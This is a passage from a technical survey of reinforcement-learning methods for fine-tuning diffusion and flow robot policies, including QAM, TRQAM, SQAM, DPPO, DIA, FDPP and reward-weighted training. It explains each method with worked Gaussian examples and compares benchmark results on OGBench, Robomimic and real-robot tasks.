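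We already know the answer should be N(2,1), whose velocity field has a simple formula. If a comes from N(2,1), then x has mean 2t and a − z has mean 2, so the velocity is

2 + (2t−1)(x − 2t)/D

Subtracting v_base leaves 2 − 2t(2t−1)/D, which simplifies to 2(1−t)/D, the same correction. The policy maps each starting noise z to the action z + 2. The steering cost, which is the integral of (2/σ²) times the squared correction, is exactly 2 nats and matches the KL divergence between N(2,1) and N(0,1).

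### Results on 50 tasks

Li and Levine tested QAM on 50 OGBench tasks in ten domains, with 12 random seeds per task. In the six manipulation domains the policies produce chunks of five actions, and three of those domains use a sparse reward. The table shows average success after a million offline training steps.

| Method | How the policy uses the critic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| QAM-EDIT | QAM plus small learned edits to its actions | 46 |
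| QAM-FQL | QAM plus a one-step policy tied to it | 45 |
| QAM | lean adjoint | 44 |
| ReBRAC | direct gradient, Gaussian policy | 40 |
| DSRL | chooses the flow's starting noise | 38 |
| Flow Q-Learning | gradient through a one-step policy | 36 |
| BAM | QAM with the full adjoint | 35 |
| FBRAC | backpropagation through the flow | 11 |
| FAWAC | imitates high-value actions more heavily | 8 |

BAM is the most useful comparison because it differs from QAM only in keeping the terms that the lean adjoint drops, which makes its gradient equivalent to backpropagation along the noisy path. Dropping those terms raised the score by 9 points. But BAM scores 24 points higher than FBRAC, which also backpropagates. BAM and FBRAC differ in both the sampler and the penalty that keeps the policy near the data, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. It is consistent, though, with Yang and colleagues'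 finding that fresh noise during sampling makes backpropagation more stable. Li and Levine conclude that backpropagation may be less of a handicap than earlier work suggested.

FAWAC aims at the same tilted policy as QAM but ignores the critic's gradient, and it comes last.

QAM wasn't the best method on every task. On the giant ant maze, ReBRAC scored 57 and QAM scored 18. On the 4×4 puzzle, QAM scored 0 and QAM-EDIT scored 39. QAM probably did worse because the tilted policy can only choose among actions the base policy already takes with reasonable probability. QAM-EDIT relaxes this constraint by letting a second network move each action a limited distance.

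In Li and Levine's offline-to-online experiments, where training continues with new experience, QAM-EDIT beat every baseline on the three-cube tasks and was the most consistent method across domains. Q-score matching (discussed below) improved faster on the giant ant maze. Flow Q-Learning was also slightly ahead there, but it was much slower on the 4×4 puzzle and the three-cube tasks. Of the settings they varied, temperature mattered most. Using more than ten flow steps didn't help.

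### A budget for departing from the base policy

QAM fixes the temperature in advance, which is risky if the critic's errors grow during training. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran QAM on Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks based on demonstrations. On one task involving a can, the loss passed 10²⁰ even with gradient clipping, and success fell from over 80% to nearly zero. Most settings they tried on two Robomimic tasks caused the same collapse.

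They explain the collapse with a bound. If the learned critic's error never exceeds ε, the tilted policy differs from the correct one by at most 2ε/β in KL divergence and by at most ½(exp(2ε/β) − 1) in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies assign to any set of actions. The paper calls this exponential amplification of critic errors, but that overstates the result. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the second bound is uninformative once ε/β passes about 0.55, and the KL bound in the same lemma grows only linearly. Still, a low temperature makes the policy more sensitive to the critic's errors, while a high one makes less use of a good critic.

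TRQAM replaces the fixed temperature with an adjustable weight λ on the steering cost. The unweighted cost is the KL divergence between the policy's noisy paths and the base policy's, which is at least as large as the KL divergence between their finished actions. After each update, TRQAM estimates the path divergence from quantities the loss already computes. It raises λ when the estimate is over a budget, which moves the policy back toward the base, and lowers λ when the estimate is under.

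In the running example, a budget of 0.5 nats gives λ = 2 and the policy N(1,1). Suppose the critic's estimate is too steep, with Q(a) = 4a. QAM with β = 1 would move the policy to N(4,1), while TRQAM would raise λ to 4 and keep it at N(1,1). The budget limits how far a wrong critic can move the policy but doesn't correct the direction. With Q(a) = −2a, the same budget gives N(−1,1).

On the 50 OGBench tasks, TRQAM averaged 68%, DSRL 46%, QAM-EDIT 45% and QAM 35%. Dong and colleagues trained all methods by imitation for 300,000 steps before reinforcement learning, which may be one reason QAM's average is lower than the 44% reported in the QAM paper. The two papers' results differ even more on individual domains, with QAM scoring 100% on the 3×3 puzzle in one and 15% in the other. TRQAM's lead over QAM is probably too large to depend on such details, but the ranking of the weaker methods might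 depend on them.

An ablation tested whether λ has to be part of the control problem. A version of QAM that added an adaptive KL penalty to the loss also avoided the collapse on Robomimic, but it drifted above its budget and its success rate dropped somewhat. TRQAM stayed close to the budget. Small budgets worked best in most domains, with the 4×4 puzzle as the main exception.

### A rougher adjoint and a stricter critic

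The lean adjoint requires a backward pass through the base network at every flow step, which takes a lot of computation for large robot models. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, introduces SQAM, a method that removes these backward passes. The team averaged the derivatives of pretrained flow policies over batches of states and found that each action coordinate's velocity depends mostly on that coordinate. SQAM therefore treats the derivative as a single number times the identity matrix, which gives the lean adjoint a closed form, and drops an exponential factor from it. The adjoint at flow time t is then −t times the critic's gradient at the finished action.

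In the running example, the action has one dimension, so the derivative really is a single number and all of the shortcut's error comes from dropping the factor 1/D. The correction becomes 2(1−t), which matches the exact one at t = 0 and t = 1 but is half as large at t = 0.5. With the ordinary flow sampler, the policy ends up at about N(1.25, 1) instead of N(2, 1), so it moves in the right direction but is no longer the reward-tilted policy for the chosen temperature.

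The scalar adjoint on its own did poorly on manipulation tasks. Dong and colleagues fixed this by training the critic with a penalty proportional to Q(s, policy action) − Q(s, dataset action), which lowers the critic's estimates at the actions the policy currently generates. Overestimates are most harmful at these actions because the policy follows the critic's gradient there.

SQAM averaged 75% on the 50 tasks, against 68% for TRQAM. Its largest gain was on the four-cube tasks, where it scored 54% against 19% for the best baseline. It did worse than TRQAM on the two-cube tasks (58% against 81%) and the 4×4 puzzle (85% against 99%). The value penalty also helped TRQAM, though much less. The paper suggests that the critic may limit this kind of training more than the policy update does. Its results support that, since a method with a cruder update and a more cautious critic beat one with an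 exact update.

They also fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into actions, on a real two-armed robot. Each method got 30 attempts per task.

| Training | Flip a plastic bag | Put a straw in a cup | Put fruit in a pot and close the lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| SQAM, offline | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| SQAM, offline then online | 25 | 15 | 13 |

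Thirty attempts leave a wide margin of error on any single task, but the improvement appears in all three.

### Two network calls instead of ten

QAM, TRQAM and SQAM all speed up or stabilize training, but the trained policy still needs several denoising steps per action. *QAMM* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the average velocity between two flow times instead of the velocity at one moment, so a single network call can cover a long stretch of the flow. In the running example, every starting noise z ends at z + 2, so the average velocity over the whole flow is 2, even though the velocity at each moment varies.

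The average velocity equals the velocity at the current moment plus a term for how the average changes along the path. QAMM puts the lean adjoint's corrected velocity into both parts of this formula and uses the result as the training target. To act, the policy jumps from noise to a rough action, mixes it equally with fresh noise, and jumps again.

Gong and colleagues tested QAMM on ten tasks in which a simulated humanoid navigates a maze. After online training, it succeeded 98.7% of the time in the medium mazes and 87.2% in the large ones, compared with 97.5% and 71.2% for TRQAM. The evidence is thin because QAMM was run with two random seeds and the baselines with eight, the settings for the large mazes were chosen using one of the reported seeds, and Gong and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. With the default settings, QAMM succeeded 75.9% of the time in the large mazes.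 QAMM also uses TRQAM's budget, but here the measured divergence is only a proxy, because the two-call policy doesn't generate actions along the paths where the divergence is measured during training.

### Using the critic's gradient at noisy actions

Evaluating the critic directly at the noisy action is a simpler way to give each step a target. Q-score matching (QSM; Psenka et al., 2024) trains the diffusion model's score at every noise level to equal the critic's gradient at the noisy action, divided by the temperature. QSM doesn't need a backward pass through the policy or a second network.

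The critic has learned only from clean actions. If the dataset covers a narrow range of them, most noisy actions lie outside that range, and the critic's gradient there may be meaningless. Even a perfect critic's gradient at a noisy action differs from the exact guidance term. Diffusion actor-critic (DAC) adds the critic's gradient to the base policy's score at every noise level, so in the running example it trains the policy to apply the same constant push that overshoots when used as guidance.

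QSM's target also omits the base policy and is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β) alone. For Q(a) = 2a with unbounded actions, this grows without limit as a increases, so it can't be normalized into a probability distribution. Li and Levine found that the original QSM learned almost nothing from offline data, so they added the usual noise-prediction loss before comparing it with QAM.

Online reinforcement learning methods may deliberately leave out the base policy, because there may be no dataset to stay close to. *Reverse Flow Matching* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) starts from a noisy action and considers which clean actions could have produced it. It gives each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with its Q-value, and the weighted average gives the training target. Some earlier methods averaged the noise each candidate implies, which uses only the critic's values, and others averaged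 the critic's gradients at the candidates. Li and colleagues prove that both estimate the same target and combine them to reduce random error. The critic only has to evaluate clean actions, but the method must draw and score several candidates for every target.

| Method | Where it evaluates the critic | How a denoising step gets its target | Policy at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSM | noisy action | critic's gradient, used as the score | no guarantee |
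| DAC | noisy action | critic's gradient, added to the base score | no guarantee |
| Reverse flow matching | candidate clean actions | weighted average over candidates | exp(Q/β), no base policy |
| QAM | finished action | backward through the base network | reward-tilted policy |
| TRQAM | finished action | as QAM, with an adjustable λ | reward-tilted policy at temperature λ |
| SQAM | finished action | gradient multiplied by flow time | approximation |
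| QAMM | finished action | as TRQAM, turned into average velocities | approximation |

The guarantee matters less in practice than the table might suggest. In Li and Levine's comparison, where all three methods had ten critics and were tuned separately, QAM scored 44, QSM with the added imitation loss 39, and DAC 36. QSM beat QAM on the medium humanoid maze, 82 to 67, and on four cubes, 19 to 3. QAM's advantage came mostly from manipulation tasks such as two cubes, where it scored 64 and QSM 33. On these tasks the policies produce five actions at a time, so there are far more ways for a noisy chunk to fall outside the critic's training data.

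## Policy-gradient fine-tuning of the denoising steps

Most of the methods described so far use the critic's gradient to decide how to change an action. Policy-gradient methods instead sample actions from the policy, record the reward that follows, and make the better actions more probable. The reward can therefore be a simple success signal from a simulator, which has no gradient.

For a policy that outputs a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ². Training multiplies this gradient by the action's advantage, so the mean moves toward actions that did better than expected and away from those that did worse.

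In a diffusion policy, the probability of a finished action is an integral over every denoising chain that could have produced it, and that integral has no closed form.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Two groups working on image generators found a way around this in 2023. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, treats each denoising step as a decision in its own right. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute, and the log-probability of a whole chain is just the sum over its steps. If r is the reward for the finished image, the gradient is

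E[ r · Σ ∇ log p(next x | x) ]

where the sum runs over the denoising steps. The reward model can be a black box, because no gradient passes through it.

DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, uses the same gradient and adds a KL penalty toward the pre-trained model. Both papers found that this kind of training can beat supervised training that weights good samples more heavily, according to Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*. The KL divergence between finished images is hard to compute, so DPOK penalizes an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences at each step. When two Gaussians share a variance σ², their divergence is

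‖μ − μ_base‖² / (2σ²)

so the penalty comes down to a weighted squared distance between the outputs of the two networks. It is the step-by-step counterpart of the steering cost in QAM.

In the running example, the base policy is N(0,1) and Q(a) = 2a. A pure policy gradient pushes the mean μ up at a constant rate of 2 indefinitely. With the penalty at β = 1, the push is 2 − μ, which reaches zero at μ = 2, the mean of the reward-tilted policy.

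### DPPO's two layers

An image generator runs one denoising chain and gets one reward, but a robot runs a new chain for every action chunk, and the reward for a chunk may arrive much later. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) nests the denoising process inside the robot's control process. In the outer process the robot moves through the world, and in the inner one the policy builds each chunk.

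In the combined process, the state is the robot's state s together with the partly denoised action, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner action. The robot stays still and the reward is zero until denoising finishes. The robot then executes the chunk and receives its reward, and the policy draws fresh noise for the next chunk.

DPPO trains on these decisions with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for making policy gradients more stable. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. For each decision it computes the ratio ρ between the decision's probability under the updated policy and under the old one, and maximizes

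min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once an update has raised a good decision's probability by the fraction ε, raising it further gains nothing. Ren and colleagues used ε = 0.01 in most experiments, a tight limit. They chose it by checking that about 10% to 20% of the decisions in a batch hit the clip.

Neither PPO nor DPPO has a KL penalty toward the base policy. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, but many rounds can add up to a large change. In principle, DPPO's target is therefore the policy with the highest reward, whereas DPOK's is close to the reward-tilted policy. How close a DPPO policy stays to its demonstrations depends on how it explores and when training stops.

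### One reward, twenty thousand decisions

If a task takes 200 actions, each built in 100 denoising steps, and gives a single reward at the end, the first denoising step is 20,000 steps away from that reward. A discount factor of 0.999 per denoising step would shrink the reward to about two billionths of its value over that distance. For this reason, Psenka and colleagues, who developed Q-score matching, had conjectured that policy gradients would work poorly on diffusion policies.

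DPPO shortens the distance in several ways. It discounts future reward only when the robot acts, so in the same example the reward is still worth about 82% of its value when discounted back to the first action. It also has the policy choose actions in chunks, which reduces the number of choices. The longest Robomimic task has up to 800 time steps, but with chunks of eight actions the policy makes at most 100 choices.

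The next issue is how to divide the credit for one chunk among the steps that built it. DPPO gives each step

γ_d^k · (return − V(s))

where the return is the discounted reward from this chunk onward, k is the number of denoising steps still to come, and γ_d is a denoising discount. The last step gets full credit and earlier, noisier steps get less. Ren and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1. On two running tasks 0.8 was the most efficient and 0.5 slowed training, and on two manipulation tasks the choice made little difference. Most of their experiments use 0.99, which leaves the earliest of ten steps with 91% of the credit, so in practice the steps share the credit almost equally.

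The value function V depends only on the robot's state, not on the partly denoised action. Ren and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that also estimate the value of an action. Both alternatives did better on Hopper, the simplest task they tried, and worse on the other three tasks. A likely reason is that values are hard to learn for long chunks of continuous actions, especially when the policy is as random as a diffusion policy.

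DPPO can also fine-tune only the last denoising steps. The engineer copies the network, freezes the original and trains the copy. When the robot acts, the original handles the early steps and the copy handles the last ones, so the base policy's weights are still in use. In most of their experiments, Ren and colleagues trained the last 10 of 20 steps. Training only three hurt performance on some tasks, but memory use grows in proportion to the number of trained steps. For policies with camera input, which had 100 steps, they switched to DDIM, a sampler that skips most of the chain, and trained five steps.

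The DPPO paper also tested the direct alternative, which estimates the finished action's probability by solving the differential equation version of the denoising process. This method improved the base policy on Hopper but did not beat DPPO, and on a task with a can its success rate fell to zero.

### Why DPPO floors the noise

The Gaussians get narrower toward the end of the denoising chain. In the usual schedule, the last standard deviation is around 0.0001, which works well for imitation but causes problems for PPO.

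If a sampled action lies 0.02 from the old mean and an update moves the mean exactly onto it, the probability ratio is exp(0.02²/(2σ²)), which is 7.39 for σ = 0.01 and 1.02 for σ = 0.1. The same movement changes the probability much more when the Gaussian is narrow. The log-probability gradient, (a − μ)/σ², is also larger for the narrow Gaussian, at 200 compared with 2.

DPPO never uses a standard deviation below 0.1 when it computes probabilities. A second floor, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, applies when the policy samples actions, because a policy that always does nearly the same thing learns nothing new. On the Square task from Robomimic, training collapsed unless this exploration floor was 0.1. Ren and colleagues lowered this floor to 0.001 at test time.

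When the two floors differ, PPO computes probabilities under a wider Gaussian than the one that produced the actions. At the start of each round, this changes only the size of the gradient, not its direction. With a sampling noise of 0.04, as in the furniture tasks, the gradient of the narrowest steps is about 16% of what the true Gaussian would give.

### Robomimic

Robomimic has four manipulation tasks of increasing difficulty. In Lift, the robot picks up a cube; in Can, it puts a can in a bin; and in Square, it places a square nut on a rod. In Transport, two arms remove a lid, move a cube and hand over a hammer. Ren and colleagues pre-trained the policies on demonstrations by people of mixed skill, using 300 per task for policies that received the simulator's state and 100 for policies that received camera images. They then fine-tuned the policies in simulation with a reward of 1 for success.

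DPPO reached success rates of nearly 100% on Lift and Can and more than 90% on Transport, averaged over three runs. It beat both Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture policies trained with the same PPO objective. With camera images as input, the Gaussian policy stayed at 0% on Transport, while DPPO learned the task.

Several critic-based methods lost performance as soon as fine-tuning began. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the new critic misjudging the actions of a policy that already works. When the only reward is for success, the policy may never recover, because once it stops succeeding it gets no reward to learn from.

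Two later papers repeated the comparison: Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, and Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*. Their success rates on Transport, in percent, are close to each other:

| Method | How it uses the reward | Yang and colleagues | Sohal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | policy gradient on denoising steps | 91 | 90 |
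| Advantage-weighted regression | imitates better actions more heavily | 11 | 7 |
| IDQL | critic picks among sampled actions | 1 | 0 |
| Diffusion-QL | critic's gradient through the chain | 0 | 0 |
| DIPO | critic's gradient moves stored actions, policy imitates them | 0 | 0 |

The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues ran the baselines with DPPO's code and settings. Neither paper tested QAM or its successors, which were designed to make critic gradients more stable. Still, Diffusion-QL also failed on Can and Square in both papers, so the problem is not limited to the hardest task.

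### Furniture assembly on a real robot

The longest tasks come from FurnitureBench, where an arm assembles furniture in several stages. Ren and colleagues pre-trained on 50 demonstrations collected in simulation and rewarded each completed stage. DPPO improved the policy in all six settings. The Gaussian policy fell to zero success in four of the six settings, except in one run.

They then transferred the policies for one task, attaching a leg to a tabletop, from simulation to a real arm with no real training data. The person running each trial did not know which policy was controlling the arm.

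| Policy | Simulation | Real robot (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fine-tuned | 88% | 0% |
| Gaussian, fine-tuned with an imitation penalty | 53% | 50% |
| DPPO | not needed for the comparison | 80% (16 trials) |

The 88% policy made jittery movements that worked in simulation but not on the real arm. An imitation penalty made the Gaussian policy's behavior transfer, but it also limited how much the policy could improve. A policy with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94% could plausibly succeed in 16 of 20 trials.

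The training conditions also differed. Ren and colleagues added random noise to DPPO's actions during training to imitate an imprecise motor controller. The Gaussian policy could not learn the task with that noise, so the 88% policy evidently trained without it. Part of DPPO's advantage on the real robot may come from the noise, although the diffusion policy's ability to train with noise is itself an advantage.

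Fine-tuning also changed how the robot handled mistakes. In one failed trial, the pre-trained policy pushed the leg down before lining it up with the hole, then let go, and the leg toppled over. The fine-tuned policy also started one attempt with the leg out of line, but it adjusted the leg's position until it went in before letting go.

### Exploring near the demonstrations

A simpler task helps explain these results: Avoid, in which a robot arm has to cross a table without touching obstacles. Ren and colleagues pre-trained a policy on demonstrations that took two routes, then rewarded it only when it arrived by the topmost one.

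In the first round of fine-tuning, DPPO's paths spread widely around the demonstrated routes. The Gaussian policy's paths were scattered more randomly, and those of the Gaussian mixture covered a smaller area. A Gaussian policy adds noise once, to the finished action, whereas a diffusion policy adds noise at each denoising step and then runs the network again, which pulls the action back toward something a demonstrator might have done. When Ren and colleagues made DPPO add noise only at the last denoising step, its paths became less orderly and it learned the Can and Square tasks more slowly.

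The denoising chain also made training more stable. As increasing random noise was added to the actions during training on Avoid, the Gaussian and mixture policies collapsed, while DPPO remained stable with at least four denoising steps.

### Where DPPO does worse

Exploring near the demonstrations helps when they already contain a good way to do the task. On one lamp-assembly setting, DPPO finished slightly behind the Gaussian policy, and Ren and colleagues suspect the task needed wider exploration. When both were trained from scratch on running tasks, without demonstrations, the Gaussian policy learned faster, and DPPO took about six times as long to run.

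DPPO also depends heavily on what the base policy learned. In a simulated kitchen task with four subtasks, when every demonstration was complete, DPPO beat three methods that keep training on the demonstrations. When most demonstrations were incomplete, it got stuck at two or three subtasks in some runs. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the same three methods needed far less experience than DPPO.

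Ren and colleagues call this need for experience DPPO's main limitation. PPO learns only from data the current policy has just collected, then discards it. One round of training on the table-leg task uses 1,000 parallel simulations of 700 steps each. At 10 actions per second, one real arm would need over 19 continuous hours to collect that much data. Sohal and colleagues used 1,000 rounds on the same task, which would take one arm more than two years.

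### Backpropagation with a policy gradient

Yang and colleagues began by comparing a diffusion policy trained from scratch with DPPO against an ordinary network trained with PPO. On two running tasks, the diffusion policy learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. They attribute this to the extra decisions that DPPO creates and propose a method that removes them, Noise-Conditioned Diffusion Policy Optimization (NCDPO).

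NCDPO draws all the random numbers for a chain before denoising starts and treats them as part of the state. The chain is then a fixed function f(s,z) of the state and the noise z. PPO needs a random policy, so NCDPO adds one final Gaussian around the result:

a ~ N( f(s,z), σ_a² )

PPO now treats each chunk as one decision, whose probability is easy to compute. Training still reaches every denoising step because the gradient is backpropagated through f, as in Diffusion-QL. Diffusion-QL starts from the critic's gradient at the finished action, whereas NCDPO starts from (a − f)/σ_a² times the advantage estimated from the robot's experience.

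On three running tasks with medium-quality demonstrations, NCDPO scored 126, 118 and 122, and DPPO scored 98, 101 and 82, where 100 is the score of an ordinary network trained with PPO. On Robomimic the two were nearly tied except on Transport, where NCDPO succeeded in 97% of attempts and DPPO in 91%. However, the two methods used different settings, which could explain some of the gap on the running tasks. NCDPO used a network with seven layers of 1,024 units and 5 denoising steps, while DPPO used three layers of 512 units and 20 steps. On Robomimic, NCDPO also used 200 parallel simulations and DPPO used 50.

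This method also involves a long product of derivatives. Yang and colleagues found that results held up as they increased the number of denoising steps, so in their experiments the product did not cause the instability reported for critic gradients. They did find another problem, which they call structure collapse. During fine-tuning, the network's loss on the ordinary noise-prediction task kept rising, even when measured on the policy's own actions. They fixed this by also training the network to imitate its own most recent behavior.

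Steering the policy later with guidance relies on the network's noise estimate matching the score of the policy's noisy actions. Once the noise predictions have drifted, they no longer match that score. DPPO has no term that keeps the predictions and the score consistent either.

### Credit for each denoising step

Sohal and colleagues keep DPPO's separate decisions and improve the credit each one gets. Their method, Denoising Intermediate Advantage (DIA), learns a value for partly denoised actions:

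V_j(s,x) = E[ Q(s,a) | s, x ]

Here x is the action after j denoising steps and a is the finished action it will become. Each step gets credit for how much it changed this value, V_{j+1} − V_j.

Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left, which is worth 0, or on the right, which is worth 1, and the policy goes right half the time. The starting noise doesn't predict the side, so the value begins at 0.5. The first denoising step raises the probability of going right to 90%, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third raises it to 100%. DIA credits the three steps with 0.4, 0 and 0.1. DPPO, without its denoising discount, would credit each with 0.5.

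The two kinds of credit give the same gradient on average. DPPO's signal, Q − V(s), differs from Q − V_j by an amount fixed before the step, which adds nothing to a policy gradient on average. Q − V_j is also the sum of the credits for this step and all later ones. The later credits average zero whatever the current step did, so on average only the current step's credit contributes to the gradient. With perfect value estimates, the benefit of crediting each step separately is therefore less noise in each update.

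Because the estimates are imperfect, DIA adds its own signal to the usual advantage instead of replacing it. It rescales the signal to the same spread as the advantage and adds half of the result. Diffuser's return network learns the same kind of quantity as V_j for whole trajectories, but DIA uses V_j only during training.

On most Robomimic tasks, DIA and DPPO succeeded about equally often, but DIA finished sooner. On Transport, the median time to completion fell by 21%. On a furniture task with a lamp, success rose from 35% to 47%. The difference was largest in the simulated kitchen, with a dataset in which no demonstration completed all four target subtasks. DIA completed all four in 69% of attempts, while DPPO and the base policy never did.

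That result also shows that reinforcement learning can move a policy's behavior far from the demonstrations. Each chunk of movement may resemble the data even though nobody demonstrated the whole sequence, so a penalty on individual chunks would not necessarily prevent this.

Sohal and colleagues checked several explanations on Transport, using the reward during training:

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
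| DIA | 375 |
| DIA trained on observed returns instead of the critic's estimate | 332 |
| DPPO | 318 |
| DPPO plus random credit of the same size | 299 |
| One value function over all denoising and robot steps | 235 |

The random-credit version rules out the idea that any extra variation in the updates would help. In the last row, which directly tests the 20,000-step problem, putting everything into one long sequence did much worse than keeping two layers.

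DIA's new values are only roughly right. In a test on Avoid, Sohal and colleagues started 400 chains from the same noise and grouped them by whether the finished action went left or right. The estimated value gap between the two groups grew from 0 at the start of the chain to 0.99 at the end, but the gap was only 0.36 according to the critic that had supplied the training target. The estimates had the right sign, which may be enough for assigning credit, but they exaggerated the gap. All the experiments were in simulation, and each round of training took 2% to 5% longer than with DPPO.

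### Flow policies

The approach needs a probability for each denoising step, and a flow policy doesn't have one, because its steps aren't random.

Sohal and colleagues describe three ways around this. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method for image generators, turns the flow into an equivalent process with random noise, much as QAM does for its training paths. It also drops the learned value function and instead compares each image's reward with the rewards of a group of samples. This comparison is harder for a robot, which would have to return to the same state to try each alternative, although it can be done in a simulator.

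ReinFlow, also from 2025, applies DPPO's approach to robot flow policies. A second network learns how much noise to add at each step, which turns the step into a Gaussian with a computable probability. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) trains flow policies without computing the flow's probabilities explicitly.

### Rewards learned from people's preferences

In DPPO's experiments the reward is the task the demonstrators were already doing. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of gradient to teach a policy something its demonstrators didn't do, such as staying out of a certain area or stacking blocks in line. Their method, FDPP, runs the pre-trained policy, shows a person pairs of images from those runs, and asks which one they prefer. A network then learns a reward r that predicts the answers:

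P(person prefers image 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀))

An option whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the labels determine only the differences between rewards. The reward for an action chunk is the sum of the rewards of the states the robot passes through while carrying it out.

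A policy trained only on a reward for neat stacking could forget the original task, because the reward doesn't measure whether the stack gets finished. FDPP therefore penalizes KL divergence from the base policy at each denoising step, as DPOK does. Chen and colleagues tested FDPP on pushing a T-shaped block and on stacking, and report that it adapted the policy to the preferences without hurting its performance on the original task. They also report that the penalty prevented overfitting to the learned reward.

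FDPP's update weights each chunk only by the reward collected during that chunk. DPPO also counts later reward, so it can reinforce a movement whose benefit comes several chunks later. In FDPP, a movement that prepares a neat stack gets no credit for the stack unless the robot completes it within the same chunk. Any ability to plan further ahead has to come from the base policy, so the KL penalty also helps preserve that ability by keeping the fine-tuned policy close to the base.

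## Reward-weighted training and distilling guidance into the policy

Policy gradients need large batches of fresh experience, and most critic-gradient methods depend on derivatives that can be unreliable. An engineer can instead train an objective into a diffusion policy with little more than the ordinary denoising loss. In weighted training, the policy still imitates actions, but better actions count for more. In guidance distillation, the engineer runs the policy with guidance, saves the actions and trains the policy to produce them without guidance. Neither method passes gradients back through the denoising chain.

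### From weighted regression to weighted denoising

Weighted training is older than diffusion policies. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, lets the current policy collect experience and then fits a new policy by maximizing

E[ exp(R/β) · log π(a|s) ]

where R is the discounted reward that followed the action. Without the exponential factor, the new policy would simply copy the old one.

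Weighting actions by the raw return R favors states where returns are high, regardless of how good each action is for its state. Suppose every action in one state returns about 10 and every action in another returns about 0, with β = 1. The first state's actions, including mistakes, then get about 22,000 times as much weight, and the policy learns almost nothing about the second state. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces R with the advantage, so that each action is compared only with the usual behavior in its own state. It also reuses experience from earlier policies, which the standard method discards after each update.

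The formula comes from the reward-tilted policy π*, whose base is the policy that collected the data. Peng and colleagues fit a network π to π* by minimizing KL(π* ‖ π), which is equivalent to maximizing the average of log π(a|s) over actions from π*. Samples from π* aren't available, but averaging over the collected actions with weights exp(A/β) gives the same average up to a constant factor for each state. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) built on this approach, using weights based on a critic's Q-values.

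These methods typically used a policy that outputs a single Gaussian, whose log-probability is easy to compute. For a diffusion policy, the denoising loss takes the place of the log-probability:

w(s,a) · ‖ε − ε̂(x, s, k)‖², with w(s,a) = exp(A(s,a)/β)

The critic contributes one number per action.

### Why the weighted loss gives exactly the tilted policy

Fix a state and a noisy action x. Many combinations of clean action a and noise ε could have produced x, and under the ordinary squared loss the network's best prediction is the average of ε over all of them. With weights, it is the weighted average:

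best ε̂(x) = E[w(a)·ε | x] / E[w(a) | x]

In the base policy's data, a clean action a appears behind x with a density proportional to

base(a) · N(x; αa, σ²)

where the second factor is the probability density of getting x by adding noise to a. The weight turns this into

base(a) · w(a) · N(x; αa, σ²)

The product base(a) · w(a) is the tilted policy up to a constant, so these are the proportions that data from the tilted policy would have. The network therefore learns the same noise predictions it would learn by imitating the tilted policy directly, and an exact sampler that uses them draws from the tilted policy. Using A or Q in the exponent gives the same result, because V(s) is the same for every action in a state and cancels in the ratio.

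Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, prove the result for diffusion models and any non-negative weight. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for flows in general, where the network averages velocities instead of noise. The flow result appears to be new. They also claim in their abstract to have the first energy-guided diffusion model that needs no auxiliary network, but Zheng and colleagues had already shown how to do this.

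For exact guidance, Lu and colleagues train a third network to predict the logarithm of the denominator E[w(a) | x], but weighted training does not need to compute this denominator.

In the running example, the clean actions behind a noisy x follow N(αx, σ²), and weighting them by exp(2a) shifts their distribution to N(αx + 2σ², σ²). The average noise is then σ(x − 2α), so the score is −x + 2α, which matches the score of the noised target N(2,1).

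Like the proof for QAM, this one assumes a perfectly flexible network and takes the critic as given. It also assumes unlimited data.

### Weights that forbid actions

Because the proof works for any non-negative weight, the weights can encode more than reward. FISOR, a method by Zheng and colleagues, uses them to encode safety in tasks such as steering a simulated car toward a goal without hitting hazards. It estimates from the dataset which states still allow the agent to stay safe. In those states, actions that keep the agent safe get the usual exponential weight, and all others get zero. In the remaining states, the weights do not depend on reward and favor actions that minimize the safety violation.

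Of the seven methods compared on 26 simulated tasks, only FISOR stayed under the safety limit on every task. Removing the part of its weighting that handles unsafe states raised the safety cost in one driving task from 0.33 to 5.46, where anything below 1 counts as safe.

A weight of zero removes an action from the training data but doesn't push the policy away from it. The network could still generate a forbidden action that lies between two permitted ones. To guard against this, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions at inference and chooses the one its safety critic rates safest, so part of the objective remains outside the policy's weights.

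### One thousand actions that count as eighteen

The weighted loss has the right answer on average, but it may take an enormous dataset to get there. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If all weights are equal, this is the number of actions. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1.

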